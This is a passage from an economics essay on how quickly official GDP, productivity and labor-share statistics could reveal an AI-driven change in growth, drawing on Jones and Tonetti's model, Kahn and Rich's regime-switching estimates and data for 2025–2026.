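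Growth accelerates in both futures. In the slow one it rises by roughly a hundredth of a percentage point a year, about a fiftieth as fast as on the half-point path above. In the fast one it rises by about a third of a point a year during the 2030s. In slides from May 2026, Jones presented a newer run of the model with somewhat faster growth in both futures, though he still concluded that growth could explode "but slowly". His example of the usual pace is the self-driving car, which has needed more than twenty years since a 2005 American race for driverless vehicles.

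The slow future could end in three ways. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. If people remain essential for 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually drops to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. In the middle case, the share of tasks that need people shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. Jones and Tonetti find that the three growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

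In the middle case, the outcome depends on a number Φ that measures how strongly automation and new ideas reinforce each other. If Φ is above one, growth explodes. If it is below one, growth settles at

Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. For the slow future Φ is 0.95 and n is 1 percent, which gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year, just short of Nordhaus's threshold. Small errors matter a great deal at this point. At a Φ of 0.9, growth would settle at 9 percent. Halving the automation rate in Jones and Tonetti's formula lowers Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3 percent. The model is therefore much more informative about the next few decades, when growth is slow in all these cases, than about where growth ends up.

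In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest case, mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes.

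Weak links do not rule out explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI in research, describes another model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The same is true in Jones and Tonetti's own fast future. The remaining dispute is over how soon machines will be able to do the hardest tasks, and a model fitted to automation between 1950 and 2023 provides little evidence about that.

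### Why a slow start fits both views

Suppose American growth stays between 2 and 3 percent until 2030. A technology boom could produce that result if firms spent those years reorganizing. So could the early years of a new growth mode, if people still had to do some essential tasks.

Slow growth would be evidence that a rapid takeoff had not yet begun. In Jones and Tonetti's fast future, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, a rate that would be easy to detect. But an economy growing more slowly could still be in their slow future or enter the fast one later.

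A quick start would be ambiguous in a different way. Several years of 3.5 or 4 percent growth would be enough to rule out Jones and Tonetti's slow future, but they would fit both a temporary boom like that of the late 1990s and the first years of a rapid acceleration.

### Growth in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) reports quarterly US GDP growth as an annual rate, which is how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. The latest rate is 4.3 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Most of the earlier figures below come from a chart by Brown (2026) in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, and the figure for early 2026 comes from BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026).

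| Quarter | GDP growth, annual rate |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 0.1% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 4.0% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.3% (first estimate) |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.1% (before later revisions) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.3% |

The figures swing widely without a clear upward trend. Growth fell almost to zero after the middle of 2025, when it had been about as fast as in the third quarter of 2026. Over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, GDP grew by roughly 2.2 percent, about the same as during 2025. The average since 1947 is 3.1 percent, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), though the workforce grew faster for much of that period.

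AI investment was one of several causes of the strong third quarter, although imported equipment offset much of its effect on GDP. The first estimate put the quarter's growth at 3.4 percent. Econbrowser found that the main change from the previous quarter in that estimate was that businesses had added more to their inventories. Such additions can raise growth for a quarter or two, but they are weak evidence about its long-run path.

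Labor productivity is a better guide than GDP, which also rises when people work more hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that productivity rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then revised the figure to 2.4 percent on December 8 (Reuters, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, 2026). The revised annual rate for the third quarter alone was 4.9 percent, but productivity is volatile from quarter to quarter, so the yearly figure is more reliable. Both yearly estimates are above the 1.5 percent typical of the years after 2004 and below the 3 percent of the boom before that.

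AI may not be the main reason for the recent productivity gains. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, argues that they largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and tighter cost control after companies overhired following the pandemic.

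So far, GDP growth has been ordinary and productivity growth somewhat elevated. This could be the start of a technology boom, but Jones and Tonetti's slow future would look much the same. Their fast future fits the data poorly, because its growth starts at 4.2 percent a year and rises. A more gradual acceleration could go undetected for some time. If GDP growth were 2.5 percent in 2026 and rose by half a point every year, it would not exceed 4.8 percent, the best year of the late 1990s, until 2031.

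## How soon a change in growth could be detected

Detection delay is the time from a real change in growth to the point at which published data show it beyond reasonable doubt. Part of the delay is publication lag, the wait for a first figure, and part is revision, since statistical agencies keep correcting their figures for years. The rest comes from noise, because quarterly growth varies so much that economists may need dozens of readings before a change stands out. Noise causes nearly all of the delay when the change in growth is small, but publication lag causes most of it when the change is very large.

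### The release calendar

BEA publishes three estimates of each quarter's GDP, then updates them every fall with data from annual surveys and tax records, according to its *Spotlight on GDP Estimates*. BEA says the fall updates cover at least the previous five years. Its *GDP (Advance Estimate), 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) gave September 30 as the date of the 2026 update. Less often, a comprehensive update changes definitions and revises the whole series.

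Gross domestic income is a useful check on GDP because it measures the same output by adding up what people and firms earn from producing it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimates it alongside the second estimate of GDP, except for fourth quarters, when the data arrive later (BEA 2024).

The Bureau of Labor Statistics needs GDP data to calculate labor productivity, so it publishes its productivity figures about a week after the GDP release. *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?* (Glaser, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) describes the timetable.

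| Statistic | First estimate | Early revisions | Later revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | About 1 month after the quarter | About 2 and 3 months after the quarter | Every fall, plus occasional comprehensive updates |
| Gross domestic income | About 2 months after most quarters | Until about 5 months after the quarter | Same as GDP |
| Labor productivity | Within 40 days of the quarter's end | A month after the first estimate, then once more | Whenever output or hours data change |
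| Total factor productivity (BLS) | Once a year, for whole years | Irregular | Irregular |

Total factor productivity figures take the longest to appear. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, call the publication lags variable and particularly long. The last release in their data set came out in November 2022 and ended with 2021. In the meantime, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a quarterly series, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment.

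A quarter also has to end before anyone can measure it. If growth changed on January 1, the first GDP figure to include the change would come out in late April and the first productivity figure in early May.

### Revisions

BEA raised its estimate of GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4 percent, in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), released on October 29, to 4.3 percent on November 25, mainly because of higher figures for investment and consumer spending. About two-thirds of the revision came from a higher estimate of spending in dollars, and the rest from a lower estimate of inflation. The first estimate of gross domestic income for the quarter, published the same day as the revision, showed growth of 4.4 percent, which supports the higher figure.

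A revision of 0.9 percentage points in four weeks is large but not rare. The average change between the first and second estimates, ignoring direction, is 0.5 points (BEA 2023), and the standard deviation is 0.63 points (BEA 2021). If these revisions follow a bell curve, a change of at least 0.9 points should happen once every six or seven quarters on average.

Revisions are bigger over longer periods, and BEA's latest estimate differs from its first by an average of 1.2 percentage points. The early estimates correctly show whether growth is above, near or below its trend only 78 percent of the time. Estimates for whole years can change too. BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024) raised estimated growth from 1.9 to 2.5 percent for 2022 and from 2.5 to 2.9 percent for 2023.

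Labor productivity figures are revised even more, because they combine revisions to output and hours worked, and because they exclude government and most nonprofits, whose output figures are revised little. Glaser and colleagues compared the first estimate for each quarter from 2000 to 2015 with the estimate five years later. The two differed by an average of 1.64 percentage points, more than the rise in productivity growth during the boom of the late 1990s. Only about half of that average revision appears within the first few months. Hours figures settle after two years, and output figures after about five.

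Averaging several quarters cancels out some of these revisions, but not all. Average productivity growth from 2000 to 2015 was 2.18 percent a year in the first estimates and 1.86 percent in the later ones.

### Noise

If productivity growth rose by one percentage point and stayed there, how many quarters would it take to be confident that the rise was real?

The answer depends on how much growth varies from quarter to quarter. In the five-year-old figures that Glaser and colleagues treat as final, quarterly productivity growth at an annual rate has a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Averaging over *n* quarters reduces the noise, and the standard error of the average is 2.9/√*n*. A common rule is to accept a rise once it is at least two standard errors, since luck alone would produce such a rise only about once in forty tries. The number of quarters needed is therefore

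n = (2 × 2.9 / rise)²

A one-point rise in growth would take 34 quarters, or eight and a half years, to detect. Rounding the standard deviation to 3 points makes it 36 quarters. The delay is inversely proportional to the square of the rise, so a three-point rise would take only four quarters.

Detecting accelerating growth needs a slightly different calculation. If growth rises by half a percentage point a year, each quarter's rate is an eighth of a point higher than the last. One test is whether average growth since the change began is above the old rate. A stricter test is whether growth is still rising, which an economist could check by fitting a straight line to the quarterly growth rates. The standard error of that line's slope is 2.9 × √(12/(*n*³ − *n*)), where *n* is the number of quarters.

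| Change in productivity growth | Time until it equals two standard errors |
|---|---|
| Rises by 1 point and stays there | 34 quarters (8.5 years) |
| Rises by 1.5 points and stays there, as in the 1990s | 15 quarters (about 4 years) |
| Rises by 3 points and stays there | 4 quarters (1 year) |
| Rises by half a point every year: average is higher | 20 quarters (5 years) |
| Rises by half a point every year: growth is still rising | 30 quarters (7.5 years) |

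The last two rows matter most for telling a new growth mode from a technology boom. After five years, economists could say that growth was higher than before, but this would also be true in a boom. They would need another two and a half years to detect continuing acceleration, and by then growth would be nearly four percentage points above its old rate. In Jones and Tonetti's slow future, where growth rises by about a hundredth of a percentage point a year, the same test would take about a century.

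A sudden takeoff would be easy to see. Growth of 20 percent is about six standard deviations above the usual 2 percent, so a single quarter might be enough to detect it, unless that quarter followed a collapse like the one in early 2020.

These figures assume, among other simplifications, that noise is independent from one quarter to the next. That is roughly true of productivity since the early 1980s, but growth also follows the business cycle, falling as a recession begins and jumping in the recovery. A recovery can therefore look like a new trend for a year or two.

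The calculation also treats the old growth rate as known, but economists have to estimate it, with some error. If they have 15 years of data on the old trend, the time needed to detect a one-point rise more than doubles, to 77 quarters. Detecting a three-point rise still takes four quarters.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the times in the table give only an even chance of detection, because random variation will put the measured rise below two standard errors half the time. For a chance of about five in six, the true rise must equal three standard errors, which takes 76 quarters for a one-point rise and nine quarters for a three-point rise.

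The amount of noise in growth data changes over time. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, measured a standard deviation of 4.19 points from 1948 to 1973, 2.99 points from 1974 to 1995 and 2.53 points from 1996 to 2002. A one-point rise in growth would have taken 71 quarters to detect at the 1948–1973 noise level and 26 quarters at the 1996–2002 level.

### How forecasters recognized past changes

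Professional forecasters have been about as slow as this arithmetic implies. In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) collected long-run productivity forecasts published during the 1990s boom by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the president's Council of Economic Advisers and a survey of private forecasters.

| Early in | CBO | Council of Economic Advisers | Survey of Professional Forecasters |
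|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

Two years into the boom, all three forecasts were no higher than before it. The large increase in the forecasts came in early 2000, about four years after productivity began to speed up. Forecasters took even longer to recognize the 1970s slowdown. It began in about 1973, but the Council still expected growth of 2.1 percent in 1978 and cut its forecast to 1.5 percent only in 1979.

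Forecasters in the late 1990s were also working with misleading data. In January 1997, official figures showed that productivity had grown by 0.7 percent in 1996, but two years later they showed 2.5 percent for the same year. A comprehensive update in late 1999 raised measured growth for much of the decade, partly because BEA changed how it measured output, and forecasters raised their estimates within months.

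Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule, called a Kalman filter, reproduces these forecasts closely:

new trend estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

If forecasters think trend productivity growth is 1.5 percent and productivity then grows by 3 percent, they raise their estimate by 0.17 percentage points, which is the surprise multiplied by a weight of 0.115. This caution makes sense when most surprises are temporary, but after a lasting rise in growth, the rule takes nearly six years to close half the gap between the estimated and actual trend. The studies behind the weight could not estimate it precisely. The rule matches the forecasts of the 1990s only when it uses the data available at the time. With revised data, its estimates would have risen steadily through the late 1990s.

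The rule would do much worse if growth kept accelerating. Suppose the trend starts at 2 percent and growth rises by half a percentage point a year. After ten years growth would be 7 percent, but forecasters using the rule would put the trend at about 4.3 percent. They would probably abandon the rule before then, but methods that worked in past booms could understate a new growth mode in this way.

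Better data would not remove the problem. Economists change their estimates of past trends both because agencies revise old figures and because later growth changes how economists interpret those figures. Goto and colleagues built a model to separate the two effects and found that both matter, but later growth matters more. For example, official total factor productivity growth for 2010 stayed near 3 percent through successive revisions. The CBO, which tries to remove the effect of the business cycle, first put the underlying rate for that year at 1.2 percent, then lowered it to 0.6 percent and in 2021 raised it to 3.0 percent. Its estimates changed mainly because it revised its view of how much of the growth in 2010 was a temporary recovery.

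### Adding pay and consumption

Tracking workers' pay and consumer spending as well as productivity can shorten the delay. James Kahn and Robert Rich, then economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, developed a model that uses all three. In standard growth theory, output, pay and consumer spending per hour worked all grow at the same rate in the long run. Each series has its own noise, so a change that appears in all three is more likely to be real.

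Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), write the model as

Q = γX + λx + z

where Q is one of the series, X is the shared long-run trend, x is the business cycle and z is noise particular to that series. The numbers γ and λ measure how strongly the series follows the trend and the cycle. A fourth series, hours worked with its own trend removed, helps to identify the cycle.

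In the model, the trend has two possible regimes. In the 2006 version, it grows by 2.9 percent a year in the high-growth regime and 1.3 percent in the low-growth one. Regimes usually last for decades. The regime can't be observed directly, so the model estimates the probability that the trend is in each one, and this estimate changes as data arrive.

A simplified example using only productivity shows how little evidence one quarter of data can add. Suppose the two regimes start out equally likely and productivity then grows at an annual rate of 4.9 percent for one quarter. With a standard deviation of 2.9 points, that growth rate is about 1.7 times as likely in the high-growth regime as in the low-growth one, so the probability of high growth rises from 50 to 63 percent.

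Data on pay and consumption made the 1990s boom much easier to detect. Using data up to the middle of 2002, Kahn and Rich found a 97 percent probability of high growth when they included these series, but only about 50 percent with productivity and hours alone, even though the boom was by then more than six years old. Adding pay helped more than adding consumption.

The full model also produced more false alarms. Its estimated probability of high growth, based only on data up to each date, reached 72 percent in 1977, 82 percent in 1986 and 67 percent in 1992. Later data lowered all three estimates to 10 percent or less. Most false alarms came during recoveries from recessions. Kahn and Rich later noted that a forecaster at the time would probably have seen weaker false alarms, because their calculation used settings estimated from the whole period, including the later boom.

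The model has a more basic weakness for detecting a new growth mode. It relies on pay and productivity sharing a long-run trend, which requires a stable labor share of income, and a new growth mode could make that share unstable. If machines replaced workers and pay fell behind output, slow pay growth would lower the model's probability of high growth even as productivity accelerated. An investment boom that held back consumption could temporarily have a similar effect. The model also has no regime faster than about 3 percent, so it could not distinguish a repeat of the 1990s boom from the start of much faster growth.

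### One quarter or two years

Two drafts of a paper by Kahn and Rich give very different delays in detecting the 1990s change in growth. The January 2003 draft puts the delay at up to two years, while the October draft, *Tracking the New Economy* (2003), puts it at one quarter. Both drafts use data up to the middle of 2002 and nearly the same model. Most of the difference comes from their definitions of the delay.

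The one-quarter figure compares the date on which the probability of high growth passed 50 percent with hindsight and the date on which it did so using only the data up to that point. With hindsight, the probability was 65 percent in the second quarter of 1998, the first quarter above 50 percent. With data only up to that quarter, it would have been 45 percent, and one more quarter of data raised it to 63 percent. The figure therefore measures how much earlier the probability passes a lenient threshold with hindsight, not the time since growth changed.

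The two-year figure fits a stricter standard, a probability threshold of 95 percent. With hindsight, the productivity speed-up can be dated by that standard to the first quarter of 1998, allowing for productivity's tendency to move about three quarters before consumption. The probability passed 95 percent in real time only with data up to the end of 1999, seven quarters later.

Both drafts use revised data, which forecasters at the time did not have. The 2006 article instead runs the model on the figures available each August. With those figures, the probability of high growth rose clearly in 1998 and was close to its final value by 1999. Kahn and Rich conclude that the model would have given a first sign of the change within a year and a conclusive one within two years.

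That count starts in 1997, the model's date for the change. Most accounts date the start of the boom to 1995 or 1996, which would make the delay three to four years. Even then, the model would have detected the change before most economists did. According to Kahn and Rich, the view that faster growth would last became widely accepted only during the 2001 recession, when productivity held up better than expected. The boom ended about three years later.

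### The mistaken reading of 2006

In November 2006, Kahn and Rich put the probability of low growth at less than 5 percent and expected productivity to keep growing by nearly 3 percent a year. Using later data, *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (Cleveland Fed, 2025), which Rich and Kahn wrote with a colleague, dates the start of a new slowdown to about 2005, before that forecast. By June 2018, the regular update of the model they used in 2006 was titled *Productivity Remains in Decade-Long Growth Slump* (New York Fed).

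For about a year from the middle of 2005, weak pay growth raised the model's estimated probability of low growth. The probability dropped after BLS revised pay upward, and Kahn and Rich called the episode a brief false alarm. The warning was in fact correct, but the slowdown did not show in the revised data.

The Cleveland Fed article counts this episode as a success because the probability of high growth had clearly fallen by August 2006 and was near its final value a year later. It shows only the August readings, so it omits the reversal that November. The model detected the slowdown within about two and a half years, but along the way it assigned a high probability to the wrong answer. A probability above 95 percent in such a model is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

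### The latest readings

The Cleveland Fed article estimated a 41 percent probability that productivity was in a high-growth regime, using data through the third quarter of 2024. A few months earlier, its model had still indicated low growth, even though productivity had grown at an annual rate of 3.6 percent over the last three quarters of 2023.

The change came mostly from BEA's 2024 annual update, along with one more quarter of data. The update raised average productivity growth since late 2019 by about 0.2 points a year. It also raised growth in consumption per hour by about 0.3 points and growth in hourly pay by 0.35 points, and these two revisions may have affected the result more. The authors doubted that generative AI had contributed much by then, since firms were only beginning to use it. They also thought the easing of pandemic supply problems explained some of the strong growth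 in 2023.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (May 2026) applies a similar regime-switching model to labor productivity and total factor productivity separately. With data up to the end of 2025, the probability of high growth was about 57 percent for labor productivity and 21 percent for total factor productivity. Because this model does not use pay or consumption, the difference between its 57 percent and the Cleveland Fed's earlier 41 percent does not show that high growth became more likely.

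Heavy investment in data centers could explain the gap between 57 and 21 percent, because it can raise labor productivity before AI makes the economy more efficient, or even if AI never does.

The same gap appeared in the 1990s. When the San Francisco Fed economists reran their model on data ending in 1997, both probabilities were rising, with the one for labor productivity ahead, but neither was conclusive. They consider this a reason for cautious optimism. But it is only one precedent, and the rerun used revised data that nobody had in 1997, so the uncertainty at the time was greater.

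The most recent productivity figures do not establish that trend growth has changed. Productivity grew 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, 0.9 points above the rate typical of the years after 2004. The standard error of a four-quarter average is about 1.45 points, so the difference is well within ordinary noise. If growth stayed at 2.4 percent, it would take about ten years of data for the difference to exceed two standard errors. Even with a trend of 1.5 percent, about one quarter in eight would be at least as strong as the third quarter, when productivity grew at a 4.9 percent rate.

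## Labor's share of income

A technology boom should move labor's share of income by a few percentage points, while full automation would push it toward zero in most scenarios. American data are hard to interpret because the labor share began a long decline around 2001, two decades before modern AI.

### How machines change the division of income

In a competitive economy with a constant elasticity of substitution, income divides between capital and labor as follows:

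capital share ÷ labor share = [a / (1 − a)] × (AK / L)^((σ − 1) / σ)

AK is effective capital, L is the number of workers and σ is the elasticity. The number a lies between zero and one and is higher when machines do more of the tasks.

Suppose capital receives 40 percent of income and labor 60 percent, a ratio of two-thirds. For capital's share to reach 80 percent, the ratio must rise sixfold, to four. Suppose also that effective capital per worker grows by 10 percent a year. At an elasticity of 1.25, the exponent on effective capital per worker is 0.2, so the ratio rises by only 1.9 percent a year and takes about 94 years to grow sixfold. At an elasticity of 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio rises by 4.9 percent a year and takes about 38 years.

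| Elasticity of substitution | Labor share at the start | After 20 years | After 40 years | Years until it falls to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 91% | 99% | Never |
| 0.8 | 60% | 71% | 80% | Never |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | Never |
| 1.25 | 60% | 51% | 41% | 94 |
| 2 | 60% | 37% | 18% | 38 |

Below one, the exponent is negative, so capital's share falls as machines multiply.

Labor's share can also fall at an elasticity below one if a rises, which happens when firms give machines tasks that people used to do. This is the more likely route in a technology boom, and the fall tends to limit itself. Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 of income and AI takes over tasks that paid them $6. Labor's share drops to 54 percent. As AI gets cheaper, the price of those tasks then falls by 90 percent relative to everything else. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3 between tasks,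 people don't buy enough extra to offset the lower price, so spending on the automated tasks shrinks from $6 to about $1.20 for every $94 spent on other things. Labor's share recovers to about 57 percent.

Labor's share can recover only if other tasks still need people. In a new growth mode, machines would keep taking over the tasks that spending moved to, and labor's share would keep falling.

### Current figures

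The most widely quoted measure covers businesses outside farming. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 53.0 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest level since the series began in 1947. This was a first estimate, published on November 5. BLS's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) gave a lower figure, but it is out of date because BLS revised its data back to 2021 in the fall. The new indexes of labor costs and prices imply a second-quarter share of about 53.4 percent.

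A broader measure divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income. It fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), which cites Commerce Department data. If it stays near that level, 2026 will be the first year below 50 percent since records began in 1929.

The official profit figures make this plausible. Employees' share was 51.0 percent in the first quarter, according to Daily Tidings' *Oregon Paychecks Fall Behind* (2026). BEA then reported that annualized corporate profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, a total of about 1.8 percent of GDP. If nothing else had changed, this would have lowered employees' share by about 0.9 points. The two shares are not exactly comparable because BEA's annual update came between them.

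A third measure is labor's share of national income, which leaves out the cost of replacing worn-out capital. That share was 54.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, also a record low, according to an analysis by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, reported in Common Dreams (2026).

| Measure | Latest figure | Pay of the self-employed | Housing that owners live in | Cost of replacing worn-out capital |
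|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share, nonfarm business | 53.0% (third quarter) | Estimated and counted as labor income | Excluded | Counted as capital income |
| Employee compensation, share of gross domestic income | 49.6% (third quarter) | Not counted as labor income | Counted as capital income | Counted as capital income |
| Employee compensation, share of national income | 54.7% (second quarter) | Not counted as labor income | Counted as capital income | Excluded |

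The levels differ because of these definitions, so a change is only meaningful within one series. The business measure also excludes government, where most of the income is pay, while the other two include it.

Even within a series, revisions can create or erase a record. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* reports that BLS announced a record low in January 2026, then announced a new record low in the spring at a higher level because it had revised the earlier figure upward. The spring figure, for the first quarter of 2026, was 54.1 percent at the time (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). By June it was 53.7 percent (Quartz, 2026), and the fall revision brought it back to about 54.0 percent.

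### When the decline began

The business measure of labor's share peaked at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 (chart in Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). It averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s (Scheid, 2026) and was still 63.9 percent in the first quarter of 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent.

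Labor's share has fallen by almost 11 points since early 2000, but about 7 of those points came within roughly the first decade, long before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, dates the start of the decline to 2001 and says it became faster after the pandemic and particularly steep over the past year, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

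Labor's share has fallen by an average of about 0.4 points a year since 2000. In the table above, with an elasticity of 1.25, it falls by nearly 0.5 points a year over the first two decades. The early part of a slow takeoff would look much like the past quarter century, which is one reason Nordhaus's test of capital's share gave a positive result before modern AI.

Inflation explains much of the steep fall over the past year. The labor share equals labor cost per unit of output divided by the price of that output. BLS found that unit labor costs rose by 2.4 percent and prices by 4.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, which lowered the share by about 0.9 percentage points. Two-thirds of that fall came in the second quarter, when prices rose at an annual rate of 7 percent. Pay usually adjusts more slowly than prices, so some of the fall could reverse without any change in technology.

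### Rival explanations

Economists have proposed many causes for the longer decline. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) lists technology, globalization, market structure, weaker unions and demographic change. Barr names technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power.

Recent data strongly support market power as an explanation for the fall in labor's share. A company with few competitors can charge more than its costs, and the extra income goes to its owners. Corporate earnings were 13.37 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). They had grown by 23 percent in a year while GDP in current dollars grew by 6 percent, so their share of GDP had risen by nearly two percentage points, from about 11.5 percent.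 That rise was about twice as large as the fall in labor's share of business output.

High profits do not prove that market power caused a fall in labor's share, since automation would also raise capital income. One way to separate the two explanations is to estimate the normal return that investors require on machines and buildings, then see how much profit remains. Simcha Barkai did this in a 2020 article, *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, and found that labor income and the normal return to capital had both fallen as shares of output, while the remaining pure profit had grown. Automation alone would have raised the normal return's share. But the estimate is sensitive to the assumed required return. A shortage of AI chips could also produce large profits for a few years in either a boom or a new growth mode.

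The timing also points to causes other than AI. In a note that Phillips quotes, the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli found that the return on capital outside finance was unusually high through early 2026 and had shifted upward around the pandemic. Few businesses were using generative AI then.

Weaker bargaining power for workers would lower labor's share even if technology and competition stayed the same. This explanation fits the pandemic period well, since employers briefly competed for scarce workers and then regained the advantage. It fits the longer record less well, because American unions have represented a shrinking fraction of workers since the 1950s, but labor's share stayed above 60 percent for most of the next half century. Globalization fits the timing better, since imports from China grew quickly after 2001.

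Other explanations concern measurement, and comparing the three measures helps to test them. The simplest involves housing. National accounts treat homeowners as landlords who rent to themselves, and almost none of this rent is labor income, so higher rents lower labor's share of gross domestic income. The business measure excludes owner-occupied homes and is also at a record low, so they cannot explain its decline.

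Depreciation, the value that capital loses through wear and obsolescence, matters more as firms buy more computers and software, which they replace every few years. Suppose a firm produces $100 of output, pays workers $60, loses $10 to depreciation and keeps $30. Labor's share is 60 percent before subtracting depreciation and 67 percent after. If depreciation rises to $15 and pay falls to $55, the firm still keeps $30, but labor's share falls five points before subtracting depreciation and only two points after, to 65 percent. Depreciation could therefore exaggerate the decline during a data-center boom, but it does not explain all of it, because labor's share of national income, which excludes depreciation, has also fallen to a record low.

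Self-employment income is harder to classify because it is partly a wage and partly a return on the business. BLS assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly wage as employees in the same sector. If a self-employed consultant makes $100 an hour and employees make $40, the other $60 counts as capital income. Michael Elsby and colleagues concluded in 2013 that this method accounted for about a third of the decline in the BLS measure up to then. Barr also attributes part of the decline to changes in how income is assigned, but still finds a downward trend after adjusting for them.

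How statisticians treat software and research could have a larger effect. Suppose a firm sells $100 of goods and pays workers $60, including $10 for programmers who write software for its own use. If statisticians treat the software as a running cost, output is $100 and labor's share is 60 percent. If they treat it as an investment, output is $110, the extra $10 counts as capital income, and labor's share is 55 percent. BEA adopted the second method for software in 1999 and for research in 2013, and applied it to earlier years too. Under this method, the measured labor share falls as firms spend more on software and research.

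Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued in 2020 that this accounting change explained the entire long-run decline in the American labor share. Their conclusion is stronger than Barr's and depends on assigning all income from software and research to capital. The method matters for AI because a company that spends heavily on training models for its own use can lower the measured labor share before those models replace any workers.

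### Why wages can rise as the share falls

A smaller share of a larger total can still be more money. Autor and Kausik start from the identity

hourly pay = labor share × output per hour

If output per hour is $100 and labor's share is 60 percent, workers earn $60 an hour. If automation lowers the share to 55 percent but raises output per hour to $115, they earn $63.25. At the lower share, they earn more than before only if output per hour rises by more than 9.1 percent.

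Autor and Kausik show that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share that maximizes wages depends only on capital per hour worked. Using US data from 1954 to 2019, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.92 and find that labor's share was above the wage-maximizing level. A 1 percent fall in the share, such as from 60 to 59.4 percent, would raise wages by 2.4 percent. They attribute about 16 percent of US real wage growth over the period to the falling share. In the other eleven rich countries they studied, labor's share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate held back wage growth by about 6 percent.

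The general point is sound, but these magnitudes are doubtful because the formula behind them depends on the unit used to measure capital, even though the choice of unit cannot affect workers' actual wages. In the formula's simplest version, with an elasticity of one, wages are highest when labor's share equals one divided by the natural logarithm of capital per hour. With $250 of capital per hour, that share is 18 percent. Measured in thousands of dollars, the same capital is 0.25, whose logarithm is negative, and the formula implies that a lower labor share always reduces wages.

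The result also assumes that technology causes labor's share to fall. Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall if the cause is market power, because firms would take income from workers without producing more. They also warn that average wages can rise while pay falls in some sectors and inequality grows.

Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay adjusted for consumer prices rose 1.0 percent even though labor's share of income fell.

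### Payments along the supply chain

The national labor share could also stay steady even as machines became able to build other machines without human labor, as in Trammell and Korinek's scenario where only consumer goods and services still need people. To detect this, economists would need to know how much human labor goes into making a machine, including labor at the manufacturer's suppliers.

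The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks labor's share of income with the network-adjusted capital share. This is the fraction of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital, including those at every supplier in the product's supply chain.

Suppose a factory sells a computer for $100. It pays $10 in wages, keeps $40 as capital income and buys $50 of parts. Capital receives 80 percent of the income earned in the factory, which looks highly automated. But if the parts makers pay $40 of their $50 in wages, capital's total is only $50, and the network-adjusted share is 50 percent. For any industry, the calculation is

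network-adjusted share = own capital income per dollar of sales + the sum of (purchases from each supplier per dollar of sales × that supplier's network-adjusted share)

Suppliers buy from one another, so capital's share of income along each industry's supply chain has to be calculated for all industries together. A share of 100 percent would mean that no one along the chain was paid for work. If machines could be made without labor, the number of workers would not limit how many could be built.

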